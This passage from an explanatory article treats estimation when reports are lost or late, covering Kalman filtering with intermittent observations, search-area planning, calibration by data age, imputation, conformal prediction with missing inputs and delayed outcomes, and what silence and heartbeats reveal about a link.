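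The formula also assumes constant rates, so it doesn't fit fog that usually lifts by noon or an airfield that closes at sunset. In these cases the system needs rates that depend on the time of day, or just the timetable.

### When reports get lost at random

The uncertainty about the airfield levels off, and the uncertainty about the boat grows slowly. But in an unstable system, errors compound. Suppose a forest fire grows by 20% an hour, and a control room estimates its size from hourly reports. A 10-hectare error in the estimate grows at the same rate, reaching 62 hectares after ten hours without a report. With a growth factor of a, here 1.2, the filter's prediction step becomes V⁻ = a²V + Q.

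Sinopoli and colleagues asked how many reports such a system can afford to lose. If each report arrives with probability p, the average variance stays bounded only when

p > 1 − 1/a².

For the fire this threshold is 0.31. A proof in Censi's *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows where it comes from. After j lost reports in a row, the variance has grown by a factor of at least a^(2j). The probability of that many losses is proportional to (1 − p)^j. The average variance is found by adding up the products of the two, which are proportional to [a²(1 − p)]^j. The sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1. Otherwise, as gaps get longer, the variance grows at least as fast as their probability falls.

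For a drifting boat a is 1 and the threshold is zero, so however rarely reports get through, its average variance stays bounded.

The result assumes that the filter has the correct linear model of the system, that the random disturbances follow bell curves, and that each report has the same chance of arriving, whatever happened to the others. The simple formula gives the exact threshold for a single quantity, but generally only a lower limit on it for several. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) addresses the harder problem of finding the exact threshold in that case. Real links tend to fail for a while and then recover. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, extended the analysis to a link that switches between good and bad periods.

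In a simulation by Sinopoli and colleagues, raising the arrival probability slightly, from below the threshold to above it, reduced the error about a thousandfold. Censi argues that the threshold depends on how one averages the error, so it doesn't separate worthless estimates from sound ones. The average size of the error, unlike its average square, stays bounded whenever p is above 1 − 1/a, which is only 0.17 for the fire. At an arrival probability of 0.25, the average error is therefore finite even though the average squared error is infinite.

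Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that if reports have any chance of arriving, the variance settles into a stable pattern, even when its long-run average is infinite. The average is infinite because of rare, very long gaps between reports. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, proposed measuring the probability that the variance stays within a chosen limit, which such gaps don't dominate.

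The control room could use this measure. Seven lost reports in a row multiply the standard deviation by at least 3.6. At any given time, the chance that the last seven reports have all been lost is 13% if p is 0.25, and 3% if p is 0.4. The link with the higher p is clearly better, but the chance falls gradually as p rises, with no sudden change at 0.31.

The threshold helps an engineer choose a radio link, but an operator in the middle of a gap needs the current variance, which the filter can calculate from the reports that did arrive. Sinopoli and colleagues note that the filter doesn't require the value of p. A simpler filter with a fixed gain tuned for a particular loss rate does considerably worse when the actual rate is higher or lower.

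### When the model of change is wrong

These figures all assume that the boat, ship or fire behaves as the model describes. A Kalman filter calculates its variance from the model and the timing and stated accuracy of the observations, not from the observed values. If the fishing crew had reported the boat 30 km downwind instead of 10, the report would have been more than five standard deviations from the filter's prediction. The filter would have moved its estimate to almost 29 km and still given a standard deviation of just under 1 km.

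A system should compare each new observation with the spread it predicted. A sighting 22.8 km from the prediction, when the expected standard deviation was about 4.2 km, means the model is wrong or the crew saw another boat. But this check works only when an observation arrives. During a gap, a filter's reported uncertainty grows smoothly whether its model is good or bad.

**A manoeuvre** can put a ship far outside a narrow prediction. Suppose the ship in the earlier example cruises at 18 km/h and turns 30 degrees just after its last report. Four hours later it is about 37 km from where it would have been on its old course, which is about nine times the predicted standard deviation of 4 km. Even under the wider nearly constant velocity model, it would be about three standard deviations away. Millefiori and colleagues say their basic model holds only for ships that don't manoeuvre, and they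 extend it to ships that change course at a series of waypoints, though the system still has to know or guess where the waypoints are.

**A sudden change of regime** makes past rates a poor guide. Suppose a front arrives just after the 10:00 report and raises the airfield's closing rate, λ, from 0.1 to 1 per hour. An hour later the chance that the airfield is open is 0.39, but a system using the old rates would still give 0.91. Similarly, the missing boat's crew may have repaired the rudder and sailed out of the search area. If the chance of that is 10%, an area with a 90% chance of containing a drifting boat has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of containing this one. Planners can account for such changes by weighting several models, but only for changes that someone has thought of.

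**An adversary** may change behaviour because nobody is watching. Ships report their position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but a crew can switch the transmitter off. *Detecting Anomalous Deviations from Standard Maritime Routes Using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues, 2018) considers a ship that goes silent, leaves its route, perhaps to hand drugs to another vessel, and then resumes its course and its reports. A model fitted to ships that were transmitting may be a poor guide to what this ship did while silent. Sinopoli and colleagues' threshold doesn't cover this case either, because the loss of reports depends on what the ship is doing.

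D'Afflisio and colleagues propose a test of whether the ship kept its usual velocity during the gap or changed velocity at least once. The test compares how well each explanation fits the contacts before and after the gap, and flags a deviation when the second fits better by more than a set margin. Engineers choose this margin according to how many false alarms they can accept.

One of their examples is a cargo ship in the Pacific that normally travelled at about 5 metres per second. It stopped its engines and met four tuna-fishing vessels, each of which stayed about 30 metres away for some 12 hours, long enough to transfer a substantial cargo. At its normal speed, one 12-hour stop would leave the ship 216 km behind its expected position. If the gap in its reports lasted a day, 216 km would be 18 standard deviations using the 12 km figure above, but only 1.25 using the 173 km figure. A model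 that overestimates uncertainty can therefore hide a deviation, so a wider uncertainty is not always safer.

The test also cannot be run until the ship reappears. If the crew made up the time lost on a detour before switching the transmitter back on, the ship could reappear where and when the model predicted, and two contacts alone would not reveal the detour.

### The farthest the boat could have gone

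The coordinator could avoid most of these assumptions by calculating the farthest the boat could have travelled. Suppose it can't exceed 10 km/h, even with a repaired rudder. At 14:00 it must then be within 40 km of its 10:00 position, plus any error in that position. This worst-case bound holds whether the boat drifted, turned or sailed straight for another island, even if its crew didn't want to be found.

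But the circle that bounds the boat's position covers about 5,000 km², and the helicopter crew can't tell from it where to look first. If the drift is random, with the same uncertainty in every direction, a circle of 235 km² around the predicted position contains the boat with 90% probability. If the boat drifts at an unknown steady speed, the 90% circle covers 930 km². The choice of model therefore changes the search area fourfold, but it doesn't affect the outer bound.

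A worst-case bound usually doesn't help with an on/off state, such as whether an airfield is open. Unless closing the airfield takes some minimum time, it could have closed a second after it was reported open.

Whether to estimate probabilities or the farthest possible distance depends on the decision. A search crew with one helicopter needs probabilities, because it has to choose where to look. A port keeping traffic clear of a drifting barge needs to know how far the barge could have drifted. A patrol trying to surround a smuggler likewise needs to know how far he could have gone, because he might exploit any model of his habits. Search planners have long built some margin into their estimates. *Search Area Determination and Search Unit Deployment* (2009) describes a manual method that allows for errors in the drift, the initial position and the searchers' navigation.

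A bound can also expose a poor probability model. If the cruising ship can't exceed 30 km/h, then after a day it is at most 288 km ahead of its expected position. The nearly constant velocity model, with its standard deviation of 173 km, gives about a 5% chance that the ship is even farther ahead. A system can rule out those positions and redistribute their probability among the remaining ones. But the bound also depends on an assumption. If another vessel is towing the boat, the 10 km/h limit no longer applies.

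### Learning the model of change from data

If nobody can write down a good model of how a system changes, a neural network might learn one. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true rule of motion is often too complex to specify reliably, and that filters built on a wrong rule can perform much worse.

Several recent methods build on KalmanNet, which keeps the filter's cycle of prediction and update but uses a neural network to learn the gain from data, so engineers don't have to specify the noise. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) points out that KalmanNet doesn't carry a variance forward as the ordinary filter does. The network's memory may track something similar, but the user gets an estimated position without a stated uncertainty.

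According to *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026), a later method reconstructs the variance from the learned gain, but it fails when there are fewer measurements than quantities to estimate. This happens, for example, when a tracker receives a ship's position and has to infer its speed. The paper presents another learned filter, intended to give calibrated uncertainty even when the physical model is incomplete and the noise is unknown.

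A better gain is of limited use during a gap, because the filter applies it only when an observation arrives. Until then, the estimate and its uncertainty depend on the prediction step. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025) uses a neural network as the model of change in that step and calculates how uncertainty passes through the network. The paper reports more accurate estimates and better calibrated uncertainty than existing methods on the Lorenz system, a standard test problem in chaos theory, and on a simpler linear system. It suggests that the method could allow longer periods between measurements. The coordinator needs that ability, but success on these test problems doesn't show that the method would work for a boat in a gale.

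Other researchers fill gaps in recorded tracks. *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026) cites a comparison with satellite observations which found that even large, centralised AIS databases lack many messages in some areas. One method it surveys fills a gap in a track as if it were a missing word in a sentence, using BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. An analyst studying last month's traffic has positions from before and after a gap, but the coordinator has only the one from 10:00.

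A learned model is also likely to be least reliable for the cases that matter most to her. Its training tracks come mainly from ships whose later positions were recorded, and most of those ships were on ordinary voyages. Boats with broken rudders and crews who switch off their transmitters are rare in the data. If the model gives a standard deviation of 4 km after four hours of silence, she has reason to trust that figure only if someone has checked it against boats that were lost for that long and then found.

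## Calibration on old and incomplete inputs

A rescue service could check its system against hundreds of past cases, find that the stated 90% was exactly right, and still have a system that is badly overconfident whenever the link is down. Suppose the system states 90% for every claim it makes. In 95% of cases it has fresh data and is right 92% of the time. In the other 5% the link is down, the data is stale, and the system is right only 52% of the time. Overall, the share of correct claims is

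0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.874 + 0.026 = 0.90,

so the system is perfectly calibrated. But a coordinator who trusts the figure during an outage expects one error in ten and gets almost one in two.

The problem barely shows in the system's average Brier score, which is 0.090. If the system stated 92% with fresh data and 52% with stale data, that score would improve only to 0.082, a difference a reviewer could easily overlook. On the stale cases alone, its score is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by always stating 50%. The service can see this only if it scores the outages separately.

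### Calibration within groups

A system is calibrated *within a group* if, among the cases in that group that it gives probability v, the share that prove true is close to v. Old data can be grouped by age, such as under half an hour, half an hour to two hours, and longer. Missing data can be grouped by which inputs are missing: only the wind, only the current, or both. The system above is two points underconfident with fresh data and 38 points overconfident with stale data.

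*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed a stricter version of this idea, called *multicalibration*, to address fairness. One example is a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that figure is the community's true average, the algorithm is calibrated for the community, but it penalises the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group of a large collection. The groups may overlap, but a program must be able to determine membership from a case's own data. Groups can therefore be defined by data age or missing inputs, which are known at the time of prediction, but not by whether a boat had already sunk, which nobody could have known in time.

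The method can start from any existing predictor and adjust its outputs step by step. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected predictor is no less accurate than the original, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. A rescue service could therefore get calibrated estimates during outages without losing accuracy on ordinary days.

Outages are rare, which is a problem because the method covers only groups that make up at least a share γ of all cases. The simplest upper bound on the number of examples it needs grows as 1/γ⁶, so halving γ multiplies the bound by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this bound, but a small group still provides little evidence.

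Suppose the rescue centre handles 400 cases a year, 20 of them during outages, and the system is right in ten of those 20. The staff can be sure that the 90% figure is wrong, because a system that was right 90% of the time would do this badly less than once in 100,000 such years. But they can't tell what figure to use instead, because ten out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 380 outage cases, or 19 years, and would still give them only one figure for outages of every length.

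They could get more cases by staging outages. They would take past cases with complete data, hide everything that arrived after a certain time, and count how often the system's claims still held. This works if real outages resemble staged ones. If the satellite link tends to fail in storms, when boats drift farther, the staged outages will make the system look better than it is.

### Filling in a missing input

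Most prediction models can't run with a missing input, such as a current wind speed reading that hasn't reached the drift model, so engineers usually fill the gap with a plausible value. Statisticians call this *imputation*.

The simplest way to handle a missing reading is to carry the last value forward. This is reasonable for a quantity that changes slowly, provided the system also uses a model of how the quantity changes to widen its uncertainty as the value ages. The repeated values can mislead anyone who looks at the record later. For example, a row of identical wind readings looks like a steady wind.

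The system could instead **fill in one estimate**, such as the seasonal average or a value calculated from nearby stations. Even if the estimate is good, the resulting interval will be too narrow. Suppose the boat drifts 0.1 km in an hour for every knot of wind, and other influences add an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 km. From nearby stations, the system estimates the wind at 18 knots, with a standard deviation of 8 knots. If it treats 18 knots as a measurement, it predicts a drift of 1.8 ± 0.5 km with 90% confidence. But uncertainty about the wind adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 km. The combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.85 km, so the 90% interval should be 1.8 ± 1.4 km. The narrower interval contains the true drift only 44% of the time.

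Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, derive the general rule for linear models with bell-curve errors. With one missing input, the shortest valid 90% interval has the width

2 × 1.645 × √(β²s² + σ²),

where β is the effect of the missing input on the outcome, s is the standard deviation of that input given everything the system does know, and σ is the standard deviation of the remaining error. A missing input that barely affects the outcome, or that the other inputs almost determine, adds little width. So a count of missing inputs is a poor guide to uncertainty, and one important gap can matter more than several minor ones.

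With **multiple imputation**, the system draws many plausible wind speeds, say 100, runs the drift model on each, and pools the predicted distributions. Some of the simulated boats drift 1 km and others 2.6 km, so the pooled distribution has about the right width. Averaging the 100 predicted distances instead would give 1.8 km again and lose the spread.

Finally, engineers can **train the model on data with gaps** and tell it which inputs are missing in each case. The model can then learn to give wider intervals when the wind reading is missing. But if the sensor used to fail in gales, the model may also learn to associate missing readings with strong wind, and might predict a long drift whenever there is no reading. Those predictions will be wrong if engineers repair the sensor and most gaps then come from the satellite link.

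Whichever method the system uses, its display should mark inferred values as inferred. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, combined and scored whatever the operators see. "Wind 18 knots" looks the same on the screen whether a sensor or a formula produced it. "Wind about 18 knots (estimated, 5–31)" lets the coordinator see that a phone call to the harbour might shrink her search area. The mark also helps other software, because a program that receives the estimate as an ordinary reading, along with the nearby stations' readings it was inferred from, will count the same evidence twice.

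### Reports that are late in a regular way

Some gaps are easier to correct because the delays follow a known pattern. During an epidemic, laboratories and clinics take days to report new cases, so the counts for recent days are incomplete. Suppose a health agency has received 40 reported cases from yesterday, and past records show that 25% of a day's cases are normally reported by this point. The likely total is 40/0.25 = 160.

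Without this correction, a steady epidemic appears to be ending. If there are 160 cases every day, and 100%, 90%, 70% and 25% of the reports for the last four days have arrived, the raw counts are 160, 144, 112 and 40.

The corrected figure is also uncertain. Even if each report has a one-in-four chance of having arrived, chance alone gives a 90% range of roughly 125 to 195. The share of reports that have arrived may also have changed. If a holiday has slowed the laboratories and only 20% have arrived, the total is 200, and if the laboratories have sped up and 30% have arrived, it is 133. An agency that publishes "160" should mark it as an estimate and give a range. In *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards*, Tessema, Shahezian and colleagues (2026) name reporting delays as one source of uncertainty in such data and report that only one of 69 Canadian COVID-19 dashboards displayed uncertainty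 visually.

The correction, called *inverse probability weighting*, counts each report four times because each had a one-in-four chance of arriving. It fails if the missing cases differ from the others in a way that affects their chance of arriving. For example, if hospitals in the worst-hit city are too busy to send reports, most of the missing reports come from that city, and the estimate of 160 is too low.

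### Conformal prediction

The methods so far need a model of the missing data or the delays. *Conformal prediction* needs much less. It takes any prediction model, good or bad, and uses its past errors to decide how wide an interval or search area to draw. In its simplest form, a rescue service would use it like this:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that nobody used to build the drift model.
2. Run the model on each, and measure the distance between the predicted position and the true one.
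3. Rank the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 km.
4. For a new boat, draw a circle of 6 km around the predicted position.

If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor drift model produces large errors and a large circle, but the coverage is the same.

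The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. This assumption fails when conditions drift. If the 99 cases all come from summer, a 6 km circle may be far too small in December.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only for average coverage, so using the same size circle for fresh and stale positions would satisfy it. Simeone shows that someone who plans for the worst case inside a 90% prediction set will do at least as well as that case 90% of the time, provided the coverage holds for the observation she actually has. If coverage holds only on average, the coordinator has no such assurance during an outage.

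The service could calibrate each group separately. With 20 past outages, it would take the 19th smallest error, which gives a coverage of 19/21, or just over 90%. This needs far fewer cases than estimating a probability to within five points, but the coverage is guaranteed only on average over all the sets of 20 outages that might have occurred. With any one set, the true coverage would typically be about six points off. The method can't be used for a pattern of missing inputs that has never occurred, because there are no past errors to rank.

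### Coverage for each pattern of missing inputs

Zaffran and colleagues prove that conformal prediction keeps its average coverage guarantee when inputs are missing, whatever the cause, as long as engineers fill the gaps in the same way for old and new cases. Coverage can still vary widely depending on which inputs are missing. In simulations with ten inputs, each missing a fifth of the time, a standard conformal method met its 90% target on average, but its coverage fell as more inputs went missing because its intervals hardly widened. This happened even though the researchers had given the model data on which inputs were missing.

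Ten inputs that can each be present or missing give 1,024 combinations, so nobody can collect enough cases of each. Zaffran and colleagues propose a solution that works like the staged outages above. When a new case arrives without a wind reading, the system deletes the wind readings from the held-out cases too, fills the gaps in the usual way, and ranks the resulting errors. The interval then reflects how well the model does without wind readings.

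One version uses only held-out cases whose missing inputs are also missing from the new case. After the deletions, these cases have exactly the same inputs missing as the new case. This version gives the most accurate intervals but can leave too few cases. Another version keeps every held-out case, including those with additional gaps, and tends to give intervals wider than necessary.

The team tested both on records of 28,855 severely injured patients, using seven inputs to predict each patient's platelet level on arrival at hospital. All the conformal methods averaged more than 90% coverage, but for patients with complete data, the standard method fell below 90% while the new ones stayed above it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out seven patterns of missing data with too few patients, so the results provide little evidence about the rarest patterns.

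The proof also requires that the gaps have nothing to do with the data. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| *Missing completely at random* | A wind sensor has a loose cable |
| *Missing at random* | Wind readings get lost in high waves, and the system knows the wave height |
| *Missing not at random* | The sensor stops working in winds above 40 knots |

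In the last situation, the missing readings are the high ones. Deleting ordinary readings from past cases doesn't reproduce that, so the gaps this creates are easier to handle than the real one.

Later work has tried to relax this requirement. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) presents two more methods whose proofs also assume data are missing completely at random, but in its simulations the coverage held in all three situations. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, offer a proof for general causes of missing data. They fill the gaps in the held-out cases by multiple imputation, delete from them the inputs that the new case lacks, and reweight the cases to correct the result. They report much narrower intervals than earlier methods at the same coverage. If the method holds up in practice, it would help the coordinator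 more than the earlier proofs, since her link may well fail because of the weather.

### When conditions drift

To keep intervals honest when conditions change, a system can learn from its recent misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept, for instance 0.1, and αₜ the share the system aims for at step t. After each forecast, the system sets

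αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With the value that Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

They tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α failed to cover the swings in the share price of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals covered close to 90% of them. Their main chart shows four shares for which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

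The rule guarantees long-run coverage with no assumptions about the data. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With the settings above, this is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 points after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream. The rule also reacts slowly. Lowering αₜ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 20 misses in a row, which would be a whole year's outages at the rescue centre.

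### Outcomes that arrive late

Gibbs and Candès's rule assumes the system receives the result of each forecast before making the next one. But a rescue centre may not know for days whether a search area contained the boat, and the mainland data centre may not receive the result until the link recovers. Several papers from 2026 address such delays.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) considers outcomes that always arrive a fixed number of steps late. If the delay is five steps, the result of forecast 1 adjusts forecast 6, the result of forecast 2 adjusts forecast 7, and so on. The method then works like five separate systems, each learning from only a fifth of the cases, so the bound on the error becomes five times as large. With a delay of ten steps and the settings above, the bound guarantees coverage only to within 18 percentage points, even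 after 10,000 forecasts.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also suggests running separate copies of its algorithm in turn. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead applies each correction when the outcome arrives, and shows that some constants in its guarantees grow in proportion to the longest delay allowed. Its experiments don't test the longer delays.

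These bounds describe the worst case. In practice, a late result is useful if conditions are still similar when it arrives. El Halabi and Brandt therefore compare the delay τ with the *memory* L of the forecast errors, which is the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. In simulations where each error partly carried over into the next, performance depended mainly on the ratio τ/L. Large adjustments worked best when the delay was shorter than the memory, but the smallest adjustments were usually best when it was longer, because the late results described conditions that had passed.

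The ratio was less informative for other kinds of change. Using it instead of the raw delay reduced the unexplained scatter in the scores by 79% when the errors themselves persisted, but by 46% when only the size of the errors persisted. When conditions switched at random between two regimes, the ratio didn't explain overall performance well. The errors were all artificial, so a rescue service would have to estimate the memory of its own forecast errors before using the ratio, and that memory might change with the season.

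When the size of the simulated errors rose and fell over time, widening intervals after large recent errors helped as long as the delay was shorter than the memory, meaning how long periods of large or small errors tended to last. Once the delay was as long as the memory, this adjustment made the intervals worse than no adjustment. For example, gusty weather at noon today should affect the size of tomorrow's search area only if gusty weather usually lasts that long.

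### Outcomes that never arrive

Some results never reach the system. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, Wang and Simeone (2026) consider an organisation that can follow only a few cases at a time, such as a hospital with few staff to track patients. If it follows only the newest cases and each result takes weeks, it will drop nearly every case before the result comes in. Their method chooses at random how long to follow each case, then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of being seen, as with the epidemic reports above.

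In one test, a model marked tumours in 2,151 medical images, with a target of missing no more than 10% of the tumour on average. Results arrived an average of 32 images late. A system that always followed the newest images reached the target only if it could follow at least eight at a time. When it could follow only one, it kept missing almost the whole tumour. The random method converged faster at all three capacities compared over time (one, two and four images).

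A failing link also tends to produce long delays in clusters. In an image-classification test, Wang and Simeone found that a version designed for independent delays had nearly twice the target error when long delays came in long runs. A more cautious version gives every case the same chance of follow-up and then waits as long as the longest possible delay. Its error stayed close to the target throughout, but its prediction sets were larger. The rescue centre would be wise to accept the larger sets, since its delays come in storms. This version still requires the longest possible delay to be known and to be short compared with the whole period of use.

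Random selection works because the organisation decides which results to lose, so the loss is unrelated to whether the forecast was right. When results are lost to a failing link or an unsuccessful search, the two may be related. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which presents a way to monitor a deployed system's error rate, proves that the method's guarantee holds when results are late only if the delay is independent of the outcomes.

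Rescue records are likely to violate this condition, because the centre learns where a boat was only if someone finds it. Suppose that during outages the search area contains 52 of every 100 boats. Crews find 90% of the boats inside the area, and passing ships find 30% of those outside it. The records then show about 47 boats inside the area and 14 outside, so coverage appears to be 76%. A conformal method that ranked the errors in these records would draw circles that are too small, and more years of the same records wouldn't help. Inverse weights would recover the true figure of 52% by counting each boat found outside the area more than three times. But the centre would have to know that ships find only 30% of those boats, and it can't learn that from the boats they found.

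## What silence and lost messages tell each side

Results that never come back can distort a rescue centre's records. A missing message may also be evidence about what is happening now, and how strong that evidence is depends on why the message might be missing.

### When silence is evidence

Suppose the coordinator is also monitoring a yacht on an ordinary passage. Records of similar boats suggest a 1% chance that it is in distress. When the link is up, an alarm from the crew gets through 99% of the time. No alarm has arrived.

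Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(distress | silence) = P(distress) × P(silence | distress) / P(silence).

On a working link, the coordinator would miss an alarm from a yacht in distress only 1% of the time, while a safe yacht sends no alarm at all. The result is

0.01 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.0001,

so the chance of distress falls from 1% to about 0.01%. If engineers have shut the link down for maintenance, no alarm could have arrived either way. The two likelihoods are equal, and the chance of distress stays at 1%.

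Now suppose the crew should also report every hour, and the latest report is missing. Boats in distress miss half their reports, and other boats miss 2%. The chance of distress is then

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.20.

| What the coordinator hasn't received | Chance of this silence in distress | Chance of this silence otherwise | Chance of distress, given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
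| An alarm, on a working link | 1% | 100% | 0.01% |
| An alarm, with the link down for maintenance | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| An hourly report | 50% | 2% | 20% |

Not receiving an alarm from a crew is reassuring because they send one only when something is wrong, but a missing routine report is worrying because it suggests that something stopped them from sending it.

If the next report is missing too, the second gap adds less evidence of distress than the first, because the two losses may share a cause. A yacht with a flat radio battery will miss every report, however safe it is. Suppose a safe boat that has missed one report misses the next 80% of the time, and a boat in distress does so 95% of the time. The second gap then raises the chance of distress only from 20% to 23%. Applying the figures for the first gap again would give 86%, because it would treat the two losses as independent.

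The coordinator learns more by checking whether other boats' reports are arriving over the same satellite. If they are, the link is probably fine. If a safe boat then misses a report only 0.2% of the time, the chance that the yacht is in distress rises to 72%. If every boat went quiet at the same moment because the satellite failed, that chance goes back to 1%.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that in his theory every data point has some chance of being missing, and the categories that the last section applied to a wind sensor differ in what that chance depends on. Maintenance stops messages from safe boats and sinking ones alike, so the loss is *completely at random* and the coordinator can ignore it. When a boat can't report because it is sinking, its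 condition is both the missing information and the reason it is missing. The loss is then *not at random*, and a coordinator who ignored it would keep her estimate at 1% when it should be 20%.

Storms are harder to handle because they can both cut the link and sink boats. Suppose it is stormy 10% of the time, and the chance of distress is 5.5% in storms and 0.5% in calm weather, or 1% overall. The link is down for 60% of stormy hours and 5% of calm ones. If the coordinator knows the weather, an outage gives her no more information about the yacht, and she should use 5.5% in a storm and 0.5% in calm weather. Rubin's theory calls this *missing at random*, meaning that once she accounts for what she has observed, the loss doesn't depend on what she hasn't observed. If she doesn't know the weather, the outage is evidence of a storm, and the chance of distress rises from 1% to about 3.4%. A system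 that doesn't know the weather and treats the outage as uninformative will therefore underestimate the risk.

### Heartbeats

In practice the coordinator often doesn't know whether the link is working. If q is the probability that it is, and outages have nothing to do with distress, the chance of not receiving an alarm from a yacht in distress is

1 − 0.99q.

With q at 0.9, silence lowers the chance of distress only to 0.11%, about eleven times what it would be if the link were certainly working. With q at 0.5, the chance is 0.5%. A better alarm would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the link is down. If the alarm got through 99.9% of the time on a working link instead of 99%, the 0.11% would fall only to 0.10%.

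A *heartbeat* reduces that doubt. The sender transmits this message at fixed times only to show that it and the link are working. When one arrives, the coordinator knows that the link was up at that moment, so she can again treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. She knows to stop relying on silence if a heartbeat is late.

Engineers have to decide how many missed heartbeats should count as a failure. Suppose a link is up 90% of the time and loses 2% of messages while it is up. After one missed heartbeat, the link still has a 15% chance of being up. After two in a row, the chance is about 0.4%, if a working link loses messages independently. With a heartbeat every ten minutes, a warning after a single miss would give about three false alarms a day on a working link. A warning after two would give one every two or three weeks, but it might take 20 minutes instead of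 ten to reveal a real failure. If an alarm is needed within five minutes of a failure, the heartbeats have to be more frequent.

Each heartbeat should include a count of the alarms sent so far, so that the coordinator can tell if one is missing. Without the count, she would see nothing wrong if the link dropped an alarm at 12:04 and recovered in time for the 12:10 heartbeat. The heartbeat should also pass through the same equipment and software as the alarm. A signal from the satellite modem shows that the modem has power, but the program that detects emergencies may have crashed an hour ago.

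### Sensors that report only changes

Silence can also carry information about a measurement. To save power, engineers can program a sensor to transmit only when its reading has changed by more than a set amount since its last message. *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015) calls this rule *send-on-delta* and credits it to a 2006 paper by Miskowicz.

Suppose a buoy last reported a wind of 20 knots and will report again if the wind changes by more than 5 knots. If the buoy and the link are working and six hours pass without a message, the wind has stayed between 15 and 25 knots, apart from measurement error. The old value is still current, as in the OPC Foundation's example of a device that reports only changes.

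This advantage depends entirely on the link. Suppose the wind has a 40% chance of leaving that range within six hours. If there is a 10% chance that the link has been down throughout, the probability that the wind has left the range, given the silence, is

0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.06.

If the chance of an outage is 50%, the probability is 25%, and if the link has certainly been down, it is the full 40%. A broken buoy also sends nothing, so even a sensor that reports only changes needs to send an occasional heartbeat message to show that it still works.

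*Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule* (Xu, Mo and Xie, 2018) derives the best estimate for a receiver that has the message loss rate but can't tell which messages were lost. The sensor transmits partly at random, with a higher probability when the reading is far from a reference value. The reference is zero in one version and the receiver's predicted value in another. If the link is working, silence suggests that the reading is close to the reference, and the receiver can treat it as an imprecise measurement. If the link lost the message, silence gives no information about the reading, and the receiver should keep its current estimate. The best estimate is an average of the estimates from these two cases, weighted by the probability of each case.

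In a one-dimensional example, the receiver predicts the wind with a standard deviation of 3 knots, and the sensor measures it with an error of 1 knot. The sensor's settings lead it to send nothing about 77% of the time. On a perfect link, silence lowers the receiver's standard deviation to 2.4 knots. If the link loses 20% of messages, there is a 24% chance that the silence comes from a loss, and the standard deviation falls only to 2.6 knots.

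Over a longer silence, the receiver has to consider every possible sequence of losses. The number of sequences doubles with each step, so after 20 steps there are more than a million. Xu and colleagues therefore also give approximate methods that need less computation. The receiver wouldn't have this problem if the sensor transmitted at times fixed in advance, because its decision to transmit wouldn't depend on the reading.

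Some engineers choose not to use this "negative information". *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) assumes perfect communication, which makes silence informative, but ignores that information to keep the estimator simple. According to *Event-based State Estimation* (2017), an ordinary Kalman filter is enough when this information is ignored. Its estimates will usually be less certain than they could be during a silence. That is a reasonable trade-off on an unreliable link, because a filter that treats an outage as evidence of a steady wind will produce estimates that are much too certain.

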